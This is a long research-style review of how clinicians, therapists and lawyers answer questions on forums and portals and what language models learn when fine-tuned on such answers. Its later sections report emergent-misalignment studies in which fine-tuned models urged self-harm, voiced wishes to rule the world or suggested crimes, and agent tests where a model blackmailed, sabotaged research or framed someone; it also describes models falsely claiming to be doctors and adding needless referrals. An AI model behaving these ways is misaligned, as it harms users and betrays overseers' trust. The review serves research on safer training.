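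Clinicians also write short replies on patient portals. In one study, their replies averaged 254 characters, or roughly 45 words, while AI replies averaged 1,471 characters (Kim and colleagues, *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, 2024). At the Mayo Clinic, the median message was just over 70 words, including a standard signature (North, Luhman and colleagues, *A Retrospective Analysis of Provider-to-Patient Secure Messages*, 2020). In a third study, 14 physicians spent an average of 2.3 minutes answering a message (Kummervold and Johnsen, *Physician Response Time When Communicating With Patients Over the Internet*, 2011). So short replies on r/AskDocs are not good evidence that volunteers take less care there than at work.

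Readers may prefer longer replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which 30 laypeople took a survey based on 59 messages from health records. Their average satisfaction was 3.05 for clinicians' replies and 3.96 for AI replies. Among the clinicians' replies, they were more satisfied with the longer ones. The raters were not the patients who had sent the messages, so they could not take into account what a patient and doctor already knew about each other.

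In a study cited by Iftikhar and colleagues, health professionals preferred a chatbot's answer to that of an r/AskDocs physician in 78.6% of cases. The forum setting probably does not fully explain this result, because doctors also rate worse than AI when they write to patients in their own health system.

Doctors' replies on patient portals are often plain in tone. In *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, Shetty, Gregor and colleagues (2026) read 1,100 patient messages at family practices in Pennsylvania and found 576 in which the patient expressed an emotion or described a difficulty or progress. Of the 483 replies clinicians sent to these, 67.9% dealt with the matter directly but added no sympathy or encouragement. Only 13.2% expressed empathy, even though the researchers counted phrases as simple as "I hope you feel better".

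Communicating in writing may not be the cause of this plainness. Shetty and colleagues note that in earlier studies of general internists, direct acknowledgement was also the most common response in person. *Patient Centeredness in Electronic Communication* reports more warmth on portals, describing care teams' messages as largely neutral and informal, but with friendliness and reassurance also prominent. The two studies coded tone differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

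Portal replies differ more clearly from forum replies in content, because a clinician on a portal can change the patient's treatment. In one exchange that Shetty and colleagues quote, a patient with a painful cyst asked whether to change the antibiotics or the date of the cyst's removal. The clinician asked whether the cyst looked less inflamed, and offered to stop the antibiotics if it did or switch to a different antibiotic if it did not. A doctor on r/AskDocs could ask the same question but could not change the prescription.

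Clinicians sometimes act on a message without writing back. Of the 576 messages, 130 got no direct reply in the same thread, and the researchers checked the records for 30 of these. In seven cases, the clinician had done something else, such as phoning the patient or refilling a prescription. In six, the clinician had replied in another thread. Nine messages did not seem to need a reply, and the remaining eight had no explanation in the record. A dataset made only from portal text would leave out the phone calls and prescriptions, whereas on a forum the text is all the help the professional gives.

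Clinics also write to patients who have not asked anything. Staff at the Mayo Clinic started about half of the 3.7 million messages that North and colleagues counted, although many of these were automated reminders. A volunteer on a forum has no comparable way to remind someone about a blood test.

Another complication is that doctors don't write all portal replies. Physicians sent about 61% of the replies in the Pennsylvania study, and another 25% came from shared office accounts. In a sample from the Mayo Clinic, 43% of the specialist nurses' replies showed that another clinician had been involved. *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* suggests that this division of work may explain why the tone of some replies did not suit the patient's message, since staff other than physicians usually received and sorted the messages. Researchers who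 compare portals with r/AskDocs should separate physicians' replies from the rest, or they will partly be comparing doctors with nurses and office staff.

Researchers comparing forum replies with portal replies would also need to code both sets in the same way. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, coded verbal features of r/AskDocs physicians' replies and compared them with ChatGPT's. Using one coding scheme for forum and portal replies to similar questions would be a fairly easy way to learn more, but it would not show whether any difference came from the doctors, the patients or the setting.

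### Legal advice

All of the comparisons above come from therapy and medicine. The reasons for expecting lawyers to give more general advice on forums come mainly from ethics opinions, which describe what lawyers should do rather than how often they do it.

A legal aid clinic could supply the missing counts if its clients consented. Researchers could compare its advice letters on a common problem, such as a landlord keeping a deposit, with Avvo answers about the same problem in the same state. For each letter and answer, they would record whether the lawyer named the deadline, cited a statute, asked to see the lease or told the person to hire a lawyer. Legal aid clients have low incomes, and clinics choose which cases to take, so researchers would have to match the cases on the money at stake and the facts in dispute.

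### The same question to the same professional

None of the studies above asked the same professionals the same question both on a forum and in practice. Doing so would isolate the effect of the setting by removing differences in who asks and who answers.

Researchers could start by writing cases with two layers. The first would be a post like those on r/AskDocs, and the second would hold facts that a professional could learn only from questions, records or an examination. In the earlier example of the woman with a sore calf, the second layer would include the sprint for her flight and her history of migraines. Each professional would then answer some cases under each of five conditions:

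| Condition | Information available | Can the professional ask questions? | Relationship and audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forum reply | Post only | No | Stranger; public reply |
| Forum conversation | Post and the poster's answers | Yes | Stranger; public reply |
| Forum conversation with records | As above, plus records | Yes | Stranger; public reply |
| Message to own patient | As above | Yes | Patient; private reply |
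| Consultation | As above, plus an examination | Yes | Patient; in person |

Each row adds something to the one before. If referrals to emergency care fell sharply between the first row and the second, the lack of questions would likely explain the higher rate in the first. If they fell only in the fourth row, the relationship or the private setting would be the more likely cause, and researchers would need another condition to tell which.

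With 40 physicians and 20 cases, each physician could answer four cases in every condition without seeing any case twice. That would produce 800 answers, 160 for each condition. Researchers would rotate the cases so that eight physicians answered each one in each condition. The same design would work for lawyers, with the lease and the tenant's state in the second layer, and for therapists, with an interview in place of an examination.

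Raters would score each answer twice, first on whether the advice was reasonable given what the professional knew, and then on whether it was right given all the facts of the case. Sending the woman with the sore calf for an urgent scan would score well on the first and less well on the second. Without both scores, raters might blame a forum professional for not knowing facts that nobody had supplied. Other raters would count questions, referrals, warnings and disclaimers.

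Someone would also have to play the patients. Medical schools already hire actors for this, but Wang and colleagues note that training them is expensive and that playing distressed patients for long periods can upset them. They propose having language models play therapy clients instead. In their tests, the models kept fairly well to a client's problems and symptoms, but less well to traits such as resistance to the therapist. Actors would be the safer choice for therapy cases, where a client's resistance can change what a good therapist does next.

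The study could also measure how professionals choose which questions to answer. For each forum case, researchers would ask the professional whether they would normally answer it, then have them answer it either way. Comparing the two groups of answers would show whether volunteers skip the questions they would handle worst.

Participants in such a study would still know that no real patient depended on them, so it would probably underestimate the effects of responsibility and legal risk. The study would need to recruit regular forum volunteers, because a doctor who has never used r/AskDocs may not write the way its volunteers do. A second group of doctors who avoid such forums would show whether the volunteers also give different advice in their own clinics.

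## What a model learns from forum answers

A model fine-tuned on forum answers learns to predict what a professional wrote in reply to a stranger's post. It picks up medical, psychological or legal knowledge, but also the habits of professionals who could usually reply only once and could not examine the person asking.

### Imitation, token by token

During fine-tuning, a model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a question and the beginning of a professional's answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the model to make the token the professional wrote slightly more likely. It usually goes through the whole dataset a few times.

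The number that the software tries to reduce is the loss. For an answer of n tokens, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, give the standard formula, here with slightly simpler symbols:

loss = −(1/n) × Σⱼ log q(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The term q(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) is the model's probability for the answer's jth token, given the question and the tokens before it. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls far below 0 as the probability approaches 0, so the minus sign makes the loss larger when the model assigned lower probabilities to the professional's words.

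Suppose 100 doctors answer the same post, and 70 open with a diagnosis while 30 open with a question. If the model gives each opening a probability of 50%, its average loss on the opening is 0.69. If it gives the diagnosis 95%, the average loss rises to 0.93, because the loss on each of the 30 questions becomes very large. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the diagnosis 70%.

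The same holds for whole answers. Leave out the division by n for a moment, and write p(y | x) for how often forum professionals give answer y to question x. The average loss on that question is then

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how much the professionals' answers vary, and training cannot change it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the professionals' frequencies. It is zero only when the two are equal, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the forum professionals do. Neither term depends on whether an answer was correct or what happened to the person who asked.

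The model also learns to leave out what professionals leave out. Each answer in the training data ends with an end-of-text marker. If a doctor stopped after two sentences without asking about allergies, the marker comes there, and training penalizes the model for any probability it gave to asking about them next. The doctor might ask every patient in her clinic about allergies, but the dataset doesn't record that.

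Dividing each answer's loss by its number of tokens, n, favors short answers. Each answer then has the same total weight, so a token in a short answer counts for more than a token in a long one. If half of the replies to a question have 20 tokens and half have 200, the loss is lowest when the model starts a short reply about 91% of the time. Developers can avoid this by averaging the loss over all the tokens in the dataset.

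Real training never quite reaches the minimum. The model starts with tendencies from its earlier training, and most questions appear in the data only once, so it has to generalise from similar ones. The dataset may also be a biased sample of what professionals write. A model trained on MedRedQA, for example, learns to imitate only the most upvoted answers.

The way a developer runs the model can strengthen a habit further. If the software always picks the most likely wording, a model that learned the 70-to-30 split above will open with a diagnosis every time.

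### When the professional saw more than the model

Missing context is information that the professional had when answering but that the dataset lacks, such as a photo, a lab report or an earlier comment. Call it z. The professional's answer depended on both x and z, but the model receives only x, so it learns an average:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) × p(z | x)

The model learns the mixture of answers professionals gave across everything they might have seen, weighted by how often they saw each thing. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) derive the same mixture for any system that imitates an expert without having the expert's information.

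In a hypothetical case, a hundred people ask on r/AskDocs whether a mole is dangerous, in nearly the same words, and 40 of them attach a photo. The program that collects the posts saves only the text.

| | Posts | "It looks harmless" | "It looks suspicious, get a biopsy" | "I can't tell, have it examined" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician saw a photo | 40 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| Physician saw no photo | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
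| Training data, photos lost | 100 | 35 | 5 | 60 |

The model learns to say "it looks harmless" with a probability of 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0, or 35%. The physicians who wrote those words had looked at the mole, but the model answers without seeing it, so it reassures people with dangerous moles as often as people with harmless ones. The physicians reassured none of the five posters whose moles looked suspicious, but the model would reassure nearly two of them on average.

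If the software always picks the model's most likely answer, everyone will get the advice to have the mole examined, which is safe. But if 60 of the posters had attached photos, with the same split of answers, reassurance would make up 52.5% of the data and everyone would get reassurance instead.

The text of a post often mentions the photo, which makes the problem worse. If all 40 posters had written "pic attached", the model would learn to reassure 87.5% of people who use that phrase. A text-only chatbot could then tell someone who types it that their mole looks fine. Developers can remove posts that refer to images, as Sambara, Mishra and colleagues did for MedRedFlag, but a text search will miss posts that include a photo without mentioning it.

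The model may also invent visual details. In the mole data, physicians write "it looks harmless" only when there was a photo, and they may go on to mention an even colour and a smooth border. Once the model has produced that phrase, the most likely continuation is a description of a mole it has never seen.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on records of the expert's choices lacks this information, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the chosen box always held the prize in the records, although the correct probability is still 50%. They propose treating the model's own choices as no evidence about the hidden fact, and updating only on observations from outside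 the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on forum answers does not do this.

They also point out that missing context does less harm when the input is detailed enough to reveal the hidden fact. If a poster writes that the mole is three millimetres wide, evenly brown and unchanged for 20 years, the text contains much of what the photo would have shown. Missing context therefore does the most harm when a post is short and vague and has an attachment.

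A model can also recover hidden facts by asking questions, but this is hard to learn from a fixed set of single replies. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) found that a learner that practises in the real setting and uses the history of the interaction can eventually match the expert, if it can recover from early mistakes. Methods that learn only from recordings of the expert struggled. Forum threads are harder still because a poster may supply a test result halfway through. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden facts that change in this way.

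Consultation sites probably have the same problem. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI systems in simulated online consultations, says patients typically start by describing their symptoms or uploading a diagnostic report. The HealthCareMagic and iCliniq datasets contain only text, so they may include a doctor's comment on a scan without the scan itself.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, took one precaution against this. They used language models to generate some of the training consultations for their Chinese medical model, and told the model playing the doctor that it could not see pictures or attachments.

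### Habits seen in trained models

ChatDoctor, which Li and colleagues released in 2023, is far behind current models, but it shows several of these habits clearly. The paper prints four of ChatDoctor's answers beside replies from iCliniq doctors and ChatGPT. Four examples are too few to show how common a habit is. ChatDoctor also learned from HealthCareMagic, where patients usually pay, so the evidence applies to r/AskDocs and CounselChat only by analogy.

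None of the four ChatDoctor answers includes a question. One person with a history of retinal detachments woke from a nap with blurred vision in one eye. The iCliniq doctor asked whether they had had surgery for a detachment, then told them to go to an emergency department. ChatDoctor gave possible causes and treatments and recommended seeing an ophthalmologist "soon".

A tester can check for this habit by typing a vague complaint such as "I have a stomachache". In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a doctor responds by asking where the pain is, how bad it is and how long it has lasted. A model that has learned to answer at once will offer a cause and a treatment instead.

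ChatDoctor also diagnosed confidently from few facts. It told a person with a one-sided headache and a heavy cold that there was "no need to worry about the brain tumor", and said sinusitis was the most likely cause. The iCliniq doctor reached the same conclusion, so the model was imitating doctors accurately, and both may well have been right. But neither asked about weakness, seizures or changes in vision.

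The training data has worse examples. Shi and colleagues reproduce a HealthCareMagic exchange in which a patient had pain and a swollen neck 36 hours after root canal treatment, and asked whether to cancel a diving trip. The doctor saw no need to postpone it. He prescribed an antibiotic without asking about allergies, and the painkiller diclofenac at twice the usual daily maximum. The antibiotic's name appears in the dataset as "Augmenting", possibly because of the grammar software that Li and colleagues ran on the replies. A model trained on this exchange would learn the dose, the reassurance and the misspelling.

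Therapists' answers can have a similar fault. In *CounselBench*, Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to categorise raters' objections to the therapists' low-scoring CounselChat answers. The most common objection, at 46.7%, was that the therapist had generalised too much or made judgements without enough context. Nobody has published a test of whether a model trained on CounselChat learns this fault. A tester could remove half the facts from a question and see whether the model becomes less certain.

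Greetings and sign-offs are the easiest habit to spot. One ChatDoctor answer begins "Hi dear, thanks for your contact to Chat Doctor", and another ends "Best wishes, Chat Doctor". The training replies are full of such lines. In *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024), Kim, Hwang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to remove them from about 112,000 ChatDoctor replies before reusing the data.

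The greetings do little harm, but some closing lines contain promises. ChatDoctor told a person with a lump near the tonsil to get in touch again if they needed follow-up, although it was a research model with no patients. A developer who finds stock phrases like these in a model's answers should check what else the model learned from the forum answers.

In a preliminary study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on doctors' replies alone. They found that its answers were short, poorly presented and sometimes uninformative, and that it could not follow varied instructions well. They blamed the doctors' lack of time, which tends to make their replies concise, informal and sometimes incoherent. They gave no figures for this study.

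A short answer is not necessarily bad, and clinicians write briefly to their own patients too. Brevity suggests a problem when the answer stays at two or three sentences after the user has asked for an explanation, or when it leaves out a warning the user needs.

ChatDoctor sometimes left out warnings even in longer answers. After lifting weights, one person had sharp back pain when breathing. Both ChatDoctor and the iCliniq doctor suggested a muscle strain as the cause and ibuprofen as treatment, but only the doctor told the person to get help immediately if the pain seriously affected their breathing.

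### Habits to expect from the data

Other habits follow from the way professionals write on forums, but researchers have not isolated them in a trained model.

A model trained on forum answers may learn to add "see your own doctor" or a lawyer's disclaimer to questions that don't need it. The sign of this habit is that the referral appears as often after a question about taking a tablet with food as after one about chest pain.

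Forum data is not always the reason a model declines to help and recommends a professional. About a third of GPT-4's answers in *CounselBench* explicitly did this, though the study had not fine-tuned the model. A developer should therefore compare the fine-tuned model with the original before attributing this to forum data. Fine-tuning could also make a model less cautious, since many HealthCareMagic doctors prescribe freely.

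A model may also falsely claim to be a doctor, because copying sentences like "I'm a psychiatrist" and "I see this every week in my clinic" lowers its training loss, even though they were true only of the verified answerers who wrote them. Testers can search the model's answers for first-person mentions of patients, training, a licence or a practice. They should also look for offers to examine the user or read their test results, which imply that the model is a doctor.

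Answers that suit one country can mislead people in another. A model trained on r/legaladvice might tell a tenant in England to look up her state's deadline for returning a deposit, and not mention that her landlord must protect the deposit in a scheme. A model trained on medical forums might recommend a drug that local pharmacies don't stock, or give an emergency number that doesn't work in the user's country.

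The likely causes of a symptom also differ between countries. ChatDoctor mentioned tuberculosis for the lump near the tonsil without asking where the person lived, though tuberculosis is a much more likely explanation in India than in the United States. The simplest check is to ask the same question several times, naming a different country each time. If the law or the available drugs differ but the answer doesn't, the model is probably using one country's rules for everyone.

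Forum questions are also skewed toward certain topics. Depression is among the most common topics on CounselChat, so a model trained on the site's answers may treat grief after a death as depression. Signs of this problem are weaker answers on rare topics and a tendency to answer an unusual question as if it were a common one.

The skew may matter less for factual knowledge than it seems. *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025) fine-tuned models on questions from one of six medical specialties at a time and tested them on all six. In no specialty did the model trained on it score best. In cardiology, for example, the highest score, 69.9%, came from a model trained on neurology. This suggests that fine-tuning helped mainly in some way other than teaching facts. The study measured accuracy, so it does not show whether tone or the habit of referring people elsewhere also carries over between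 topics.

### Comparing models with different training

ChatDoctor scored slightly higher than ChatGPT when Li and colleagues compared both models' answers with replies from iCliniq doctors. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, ChatDoctor scored 0.8446 and ChatGPT scored 0.8406. The difference was statistically significant, but it shows only that ChatDoctor wrote more like online doctors, not that it gave better advice. Some of the similarity may come from greetings and phrasing.

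Kim and colleagues later ran a better test of content, using 201 real clinical questions. Healthcare experts had written answers to these questions and marked the points that an answer must include. ChatDoctor covered 63.0% of these points, and Mistral-Instruct, a general model of the same size, covered 62.4%. The share of answers that did not contradict the experts was also similar, at 89.1% and 88.1%. GPT-4 covered 81.0% of the points.

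ChatDoctor did about as well as Mistral-Instruct, a general model, despite the flaws in ChatDoctor's training data. The two started from different base models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the doctors' replies.

In the pilot study for *CounselBench*, Li and colleagues tried two specialised models, MentalLLaMA and Meditron, on open-ended mental health questions. Both did poorly, and the researchers suggested narrow fine-tuning or a lack of training in following instructions as the cause. Neither model learned mainly from professionals' forum answers. MentalLLaMA was trained to analyse social media posts for signs of mental health problems, and Meditron was trained largely on medical literature. The results show that specialised training does not guarantee good advice, but they provide little evidence about CounselChat or r/AskDocs as training data.

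Specialised medical training often adds less than developers expect. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, after fine-tuning both on questions about clinical notes. The two were statistically tied in 90.7% of the comparisons, and the medical model did better in 6.7%.

Heavy training on question-and-answer pairs can also weaken other skills. *Fine-Tuning Medical Language Models for Enhanced Long-Contextual Understanding and Domain Expertise* (2024) found that such training left some medical models worse at using long texts in open-book exams. Further training on general data greatly improved these models but slightly weakened those that already read well. A developer who trains on short forum posts should therefore check that the model can still read a long lease or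 discharge letter.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to comparing training data directly by training one version of HuatuoGPT only on data from doctors and another only on text from ChatGPT. They asked both about small blisters on the hands and peeling fingers. The version trained on doctors' data suggested eczema or contact dermatitis, then asked whether the blisters itched and whether other skin was affected. The version trained on ChatGPT's text suggested eczema, advised a hospital visit and listed five things to do in the meantime, without asking any questions.

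This seems to contradict the expectation that doctors' online replies teach a model not to ask questions. But the "real" data included conversations of several turns, in which doctors do ask questions. It also included doctors' single replies, which a language model had rewritten with instructions to ask for more information where necessary. The questions may therefore come from the conversations or from the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues combined both kinds of data in the final HuatuoGPT.

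The study by Shi and colleagues, published in November 2026, comes closest to a controlled experiment. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the safety of all of the roughly 100,000 HealthCareMagic replies on five levels, and only 27.68% fell into the two safest. They then trained two general models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on different mixtures of 50,000 original replies and a "safety set". The safety set consisted mostly of replies that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten to be safer, and clinicians had checked more than half of it. For each model, every run had the same starting point and number of training steps.

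| Share of training examples from the safety set | Llama: safe answers | Llama: medical quality | Qwen: safe answers | Qwen: medical quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 19.9% | 69.7% | 33.5% |
| Half | 55.6% | 21.3% | 78.5% | 34.2% |
| All | 74.7% | 19.8% | 86.3% | 33.0% |

The safety figures come from GPT-4's judgments of answers to 466 patient questions, and the quality figures come from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written scoring criteria. Replacing the doctors' own wording nearly doubled Llama's share of safe answers and left its medical quality almost unchanged. So the style of the training answers had a large effect on the model's behaviour, even though they all derived from the same site.

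The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers rewrote the replies to avoid the same five kinds of risk that the judge looked for. One of these was acting as a medical professional, for example by choosing a drug or dose for an individual, which doctors may legitimately do for their own patients. Some of the answers judged unsafe may therefore be unsafe only when a chatbot gives them. Clinicians agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on 88.8% of 480 answers from related models, but they were also judging safety, so their agreement doesn't show whether a patient would have been better off.

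Shi and colleagues also do not report how the two models scored before any medical training, so the original replies may have made the models less safe than before, or may have improved them less than the rewritten replies did. They also did not test whether wrong medical advice caused misbehaviour on other subjects.

Recent comparisons of training data for mental health models have not included forum answers. *MentalChat16K* (2025) fine-tuned models on artificial conversations, real interview data, or both, and all three approaches generally improved on the original models. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the models trained on artificial conversations higher. GPT-3.5 had written those conversations, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4 favored language like its own. *MAGneT* (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama model separately on three sets of counselling data, none of them from a public forum.

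Adding CounselChat to an experiment like *MAGneT*'s would take fairly little work. *MAGneT*'s training set has 5,400 counsellor responses, more than twice the number of answers in CounselChat, so researchers would need to cut the larger sets to the same size. They should also include the model without fine-tuning and count how often each version's responses contain a question, a referral elsewhere or a claim to be a therapist. Training another version on CounselChat answers with the greetings and disclaimers removed would show how much of the difference comes from surface phrasing.

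## When wrong advice in the data spreads to other behaviour

A model trained on a wrong dose will probably repeat it, which is ordinary imitation. But when researchers trained models on bad medical or financial advice, some of the models also recommended self-harm or expressed a desire to take over the world when asked about unrelated things. This broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

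Most of these experiments used deliberately wrong answers. Wrong answers on forums are mostly honest mistakes mixed in with sound answers, so the results may not carry over to a dataset like MedRedQA.

### Training on deliberately wrong answers

Betley and colleagues first described the effect in models trained to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training on bad advice would have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot.

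The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A model-based grader counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical actions. Every set of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, and the correct sets did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

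Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave satirical or absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent. Still, developers should not expect to remove the risk by filtering only the ridiculous answers out of a dataset.

To find out why the effect spreads, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, some of which people can interpret. One pattern, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other patterns with similar effects involved sarcasm, including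 sarcastic bad advice.

Their explanation is that a language model learns during its original training to write as many kinds of character. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful one to give wrong advice, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on a set of wrong answers, but it also makes the model more likely to show the character's other habits.

Safety measures applied before fine-tuning offered little protection. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the normal version. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose original training data included more favourable writing about AI could still become misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

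### How much wrong advice it takes

Forum datasets mix right and wrong answers, so the share of wrong ones matters. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and wrong answers, each containing 6,000 in total. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared at 75%. The toxic persona pattern was already more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The researchers warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, because people who deliberately plant bad examples have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

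Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o with health, law, finance and code. These are the shares of harmful answers that their finance models gave to questions not directly about finance:

| Wrong answers in the training data | Obvious errors | Subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |
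| 10% | 0% | 0% |

The paper prints exactly the same figures for health, presumably by mistake, so they cannot confirm or contradict the 25% result for health advice. It also describes the effect of 10–25% wrong data as insignificant in one place and dramatic in another.

The figures for advice within each field are more useful. When 10% of the training answers were obviously wrong, the health and law models each answered 100 test questions without giving a dangerous answer. But the judge rated only 42 of the health model's answers excellent, compared with 92 of the original GPT-4o's, and only 9 of the law model's, compared with 78. The wrong answers may not have caused these drops, since the training answers may have been plainer than GPT-4o's own, and Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on correct answers alone for comparison.

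Mixing in ordinary chat data can help too, though not reliably. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), half of the training data was bad advice and half was general chat. Only one of the six models, trained on risky financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at 18%. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) used the same proportions with bad medical advice and a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, and 28.5% of that model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. The same share of bad advice may therefore cause significant misalignment in one model but not in another.

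A model can also score low on standard tests for misalignment and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes. Every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other dish was safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Other models, trained on data with only 5% insecure code, still misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python code.

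In a forum dataset, the cue could be a topic where bad answers are concentrated, such as supplements, or just the style of a Reddit post. A developer should therefore write some of the general test questions as forum posts.

Developers can often reverse this misalignment with a little more training. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%. Some other bad behaviours did not fully return to normal, even with longer training.

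How well further training repairs a misaligned model depends on the data used. After 107 further training steps on correct medical answers, the misalignment rate in Epifano's model fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same number of steps on ordinary chat reduced it only to 14.9%. Dubiński and colleagues found that some models were still misaligned after training on 10,000 examples of good chat when a prompt resembled the insecure code they had first trained on.

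### Which wrong answers do the most damage

If all wrong answers did equal harm, it would not matter which ones a developer removed. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, tested this with some of OpenAI's sets of bad advice. In Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, they trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. They then estimated how much each one had contributed to the misalignment, starting from a standard formula:

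influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇φ is the direction in which changing the model's weights would make it more misaligned, and ∇ℓ is the direction that would increase its loss on one training answer. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the opposite direction to ∇ℓ. H describes how the total loss curves in different directions. An answer has high influence if learning it also pushes the model towards misalignment. Calculating H exactly for a language model would take a great deal of computation, so the researchers approximated it.

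The researchers checked the influence scores by removing answers and retraining, with 12 training runs for each version of the dataset. Models trained on the full set had a misalignment rate of about 45%, and removing a random 20% of the answers barely changed it. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, but removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, so a developer who removes only some of the bad advice could make the model worse.

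The influential answers tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, although these traits explained only part of the difference in influence. One influential answer told a customer service worker to explain a three-year career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential told an engineer with 14 years' experience to take a beginners' course. A busy professional on a forum is much more likely to make the second kind of mistake.

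This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that subtle errors are slightly worse. Both results may hold, because OpenAI compared whole datasets, whereas EleutherAI ranked answers within a single dataset. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice misaligned the model about as much as training on the full set, and even a 5% chosen for low influence gave a misalignment rate of about 20%.

The answers ranked as worst also varied with the model used to score them. When the researchers scored the same car advice with different models, the rank correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. A list of harmful answers made with one model is therefore a weak guide for another. A developer also has to train a misaligned model before making the list.

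Epifano took a random quarter of the bad medical answers in his half-and-half mixture and compared deleting them with correcting them. Deleting them lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 26.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Having a language model replace them with correct answers to the same questions lowered it to 19.5%.

The remaining share of bad advice cannot explain this. When Epifano deleted half of the bad answers, the rest made up a third of the remaining data, and the rate was 26.3%. When he corrected only a quarter of them, the rest made up 37.5% of the data, yet the rate was much lower. Correct medical answers seem to counteract bad ones in a way that removing the bad ones does not. This is mildly encouraging for forum data, where the sound answers cover the same field as the wrong ones.

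### When good advice spreads

Training on advice can also improve behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests Anthropic used in which its model Claude acts as an agent in a fictional organisation and can pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases on average.

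The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. When the answers also reasoned about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

They then tried a set of conversations in which the user faced a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model only gave advice. Training on these conversations worked about as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with a twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, whereas the gains from test-like scenarios had not carried over well.

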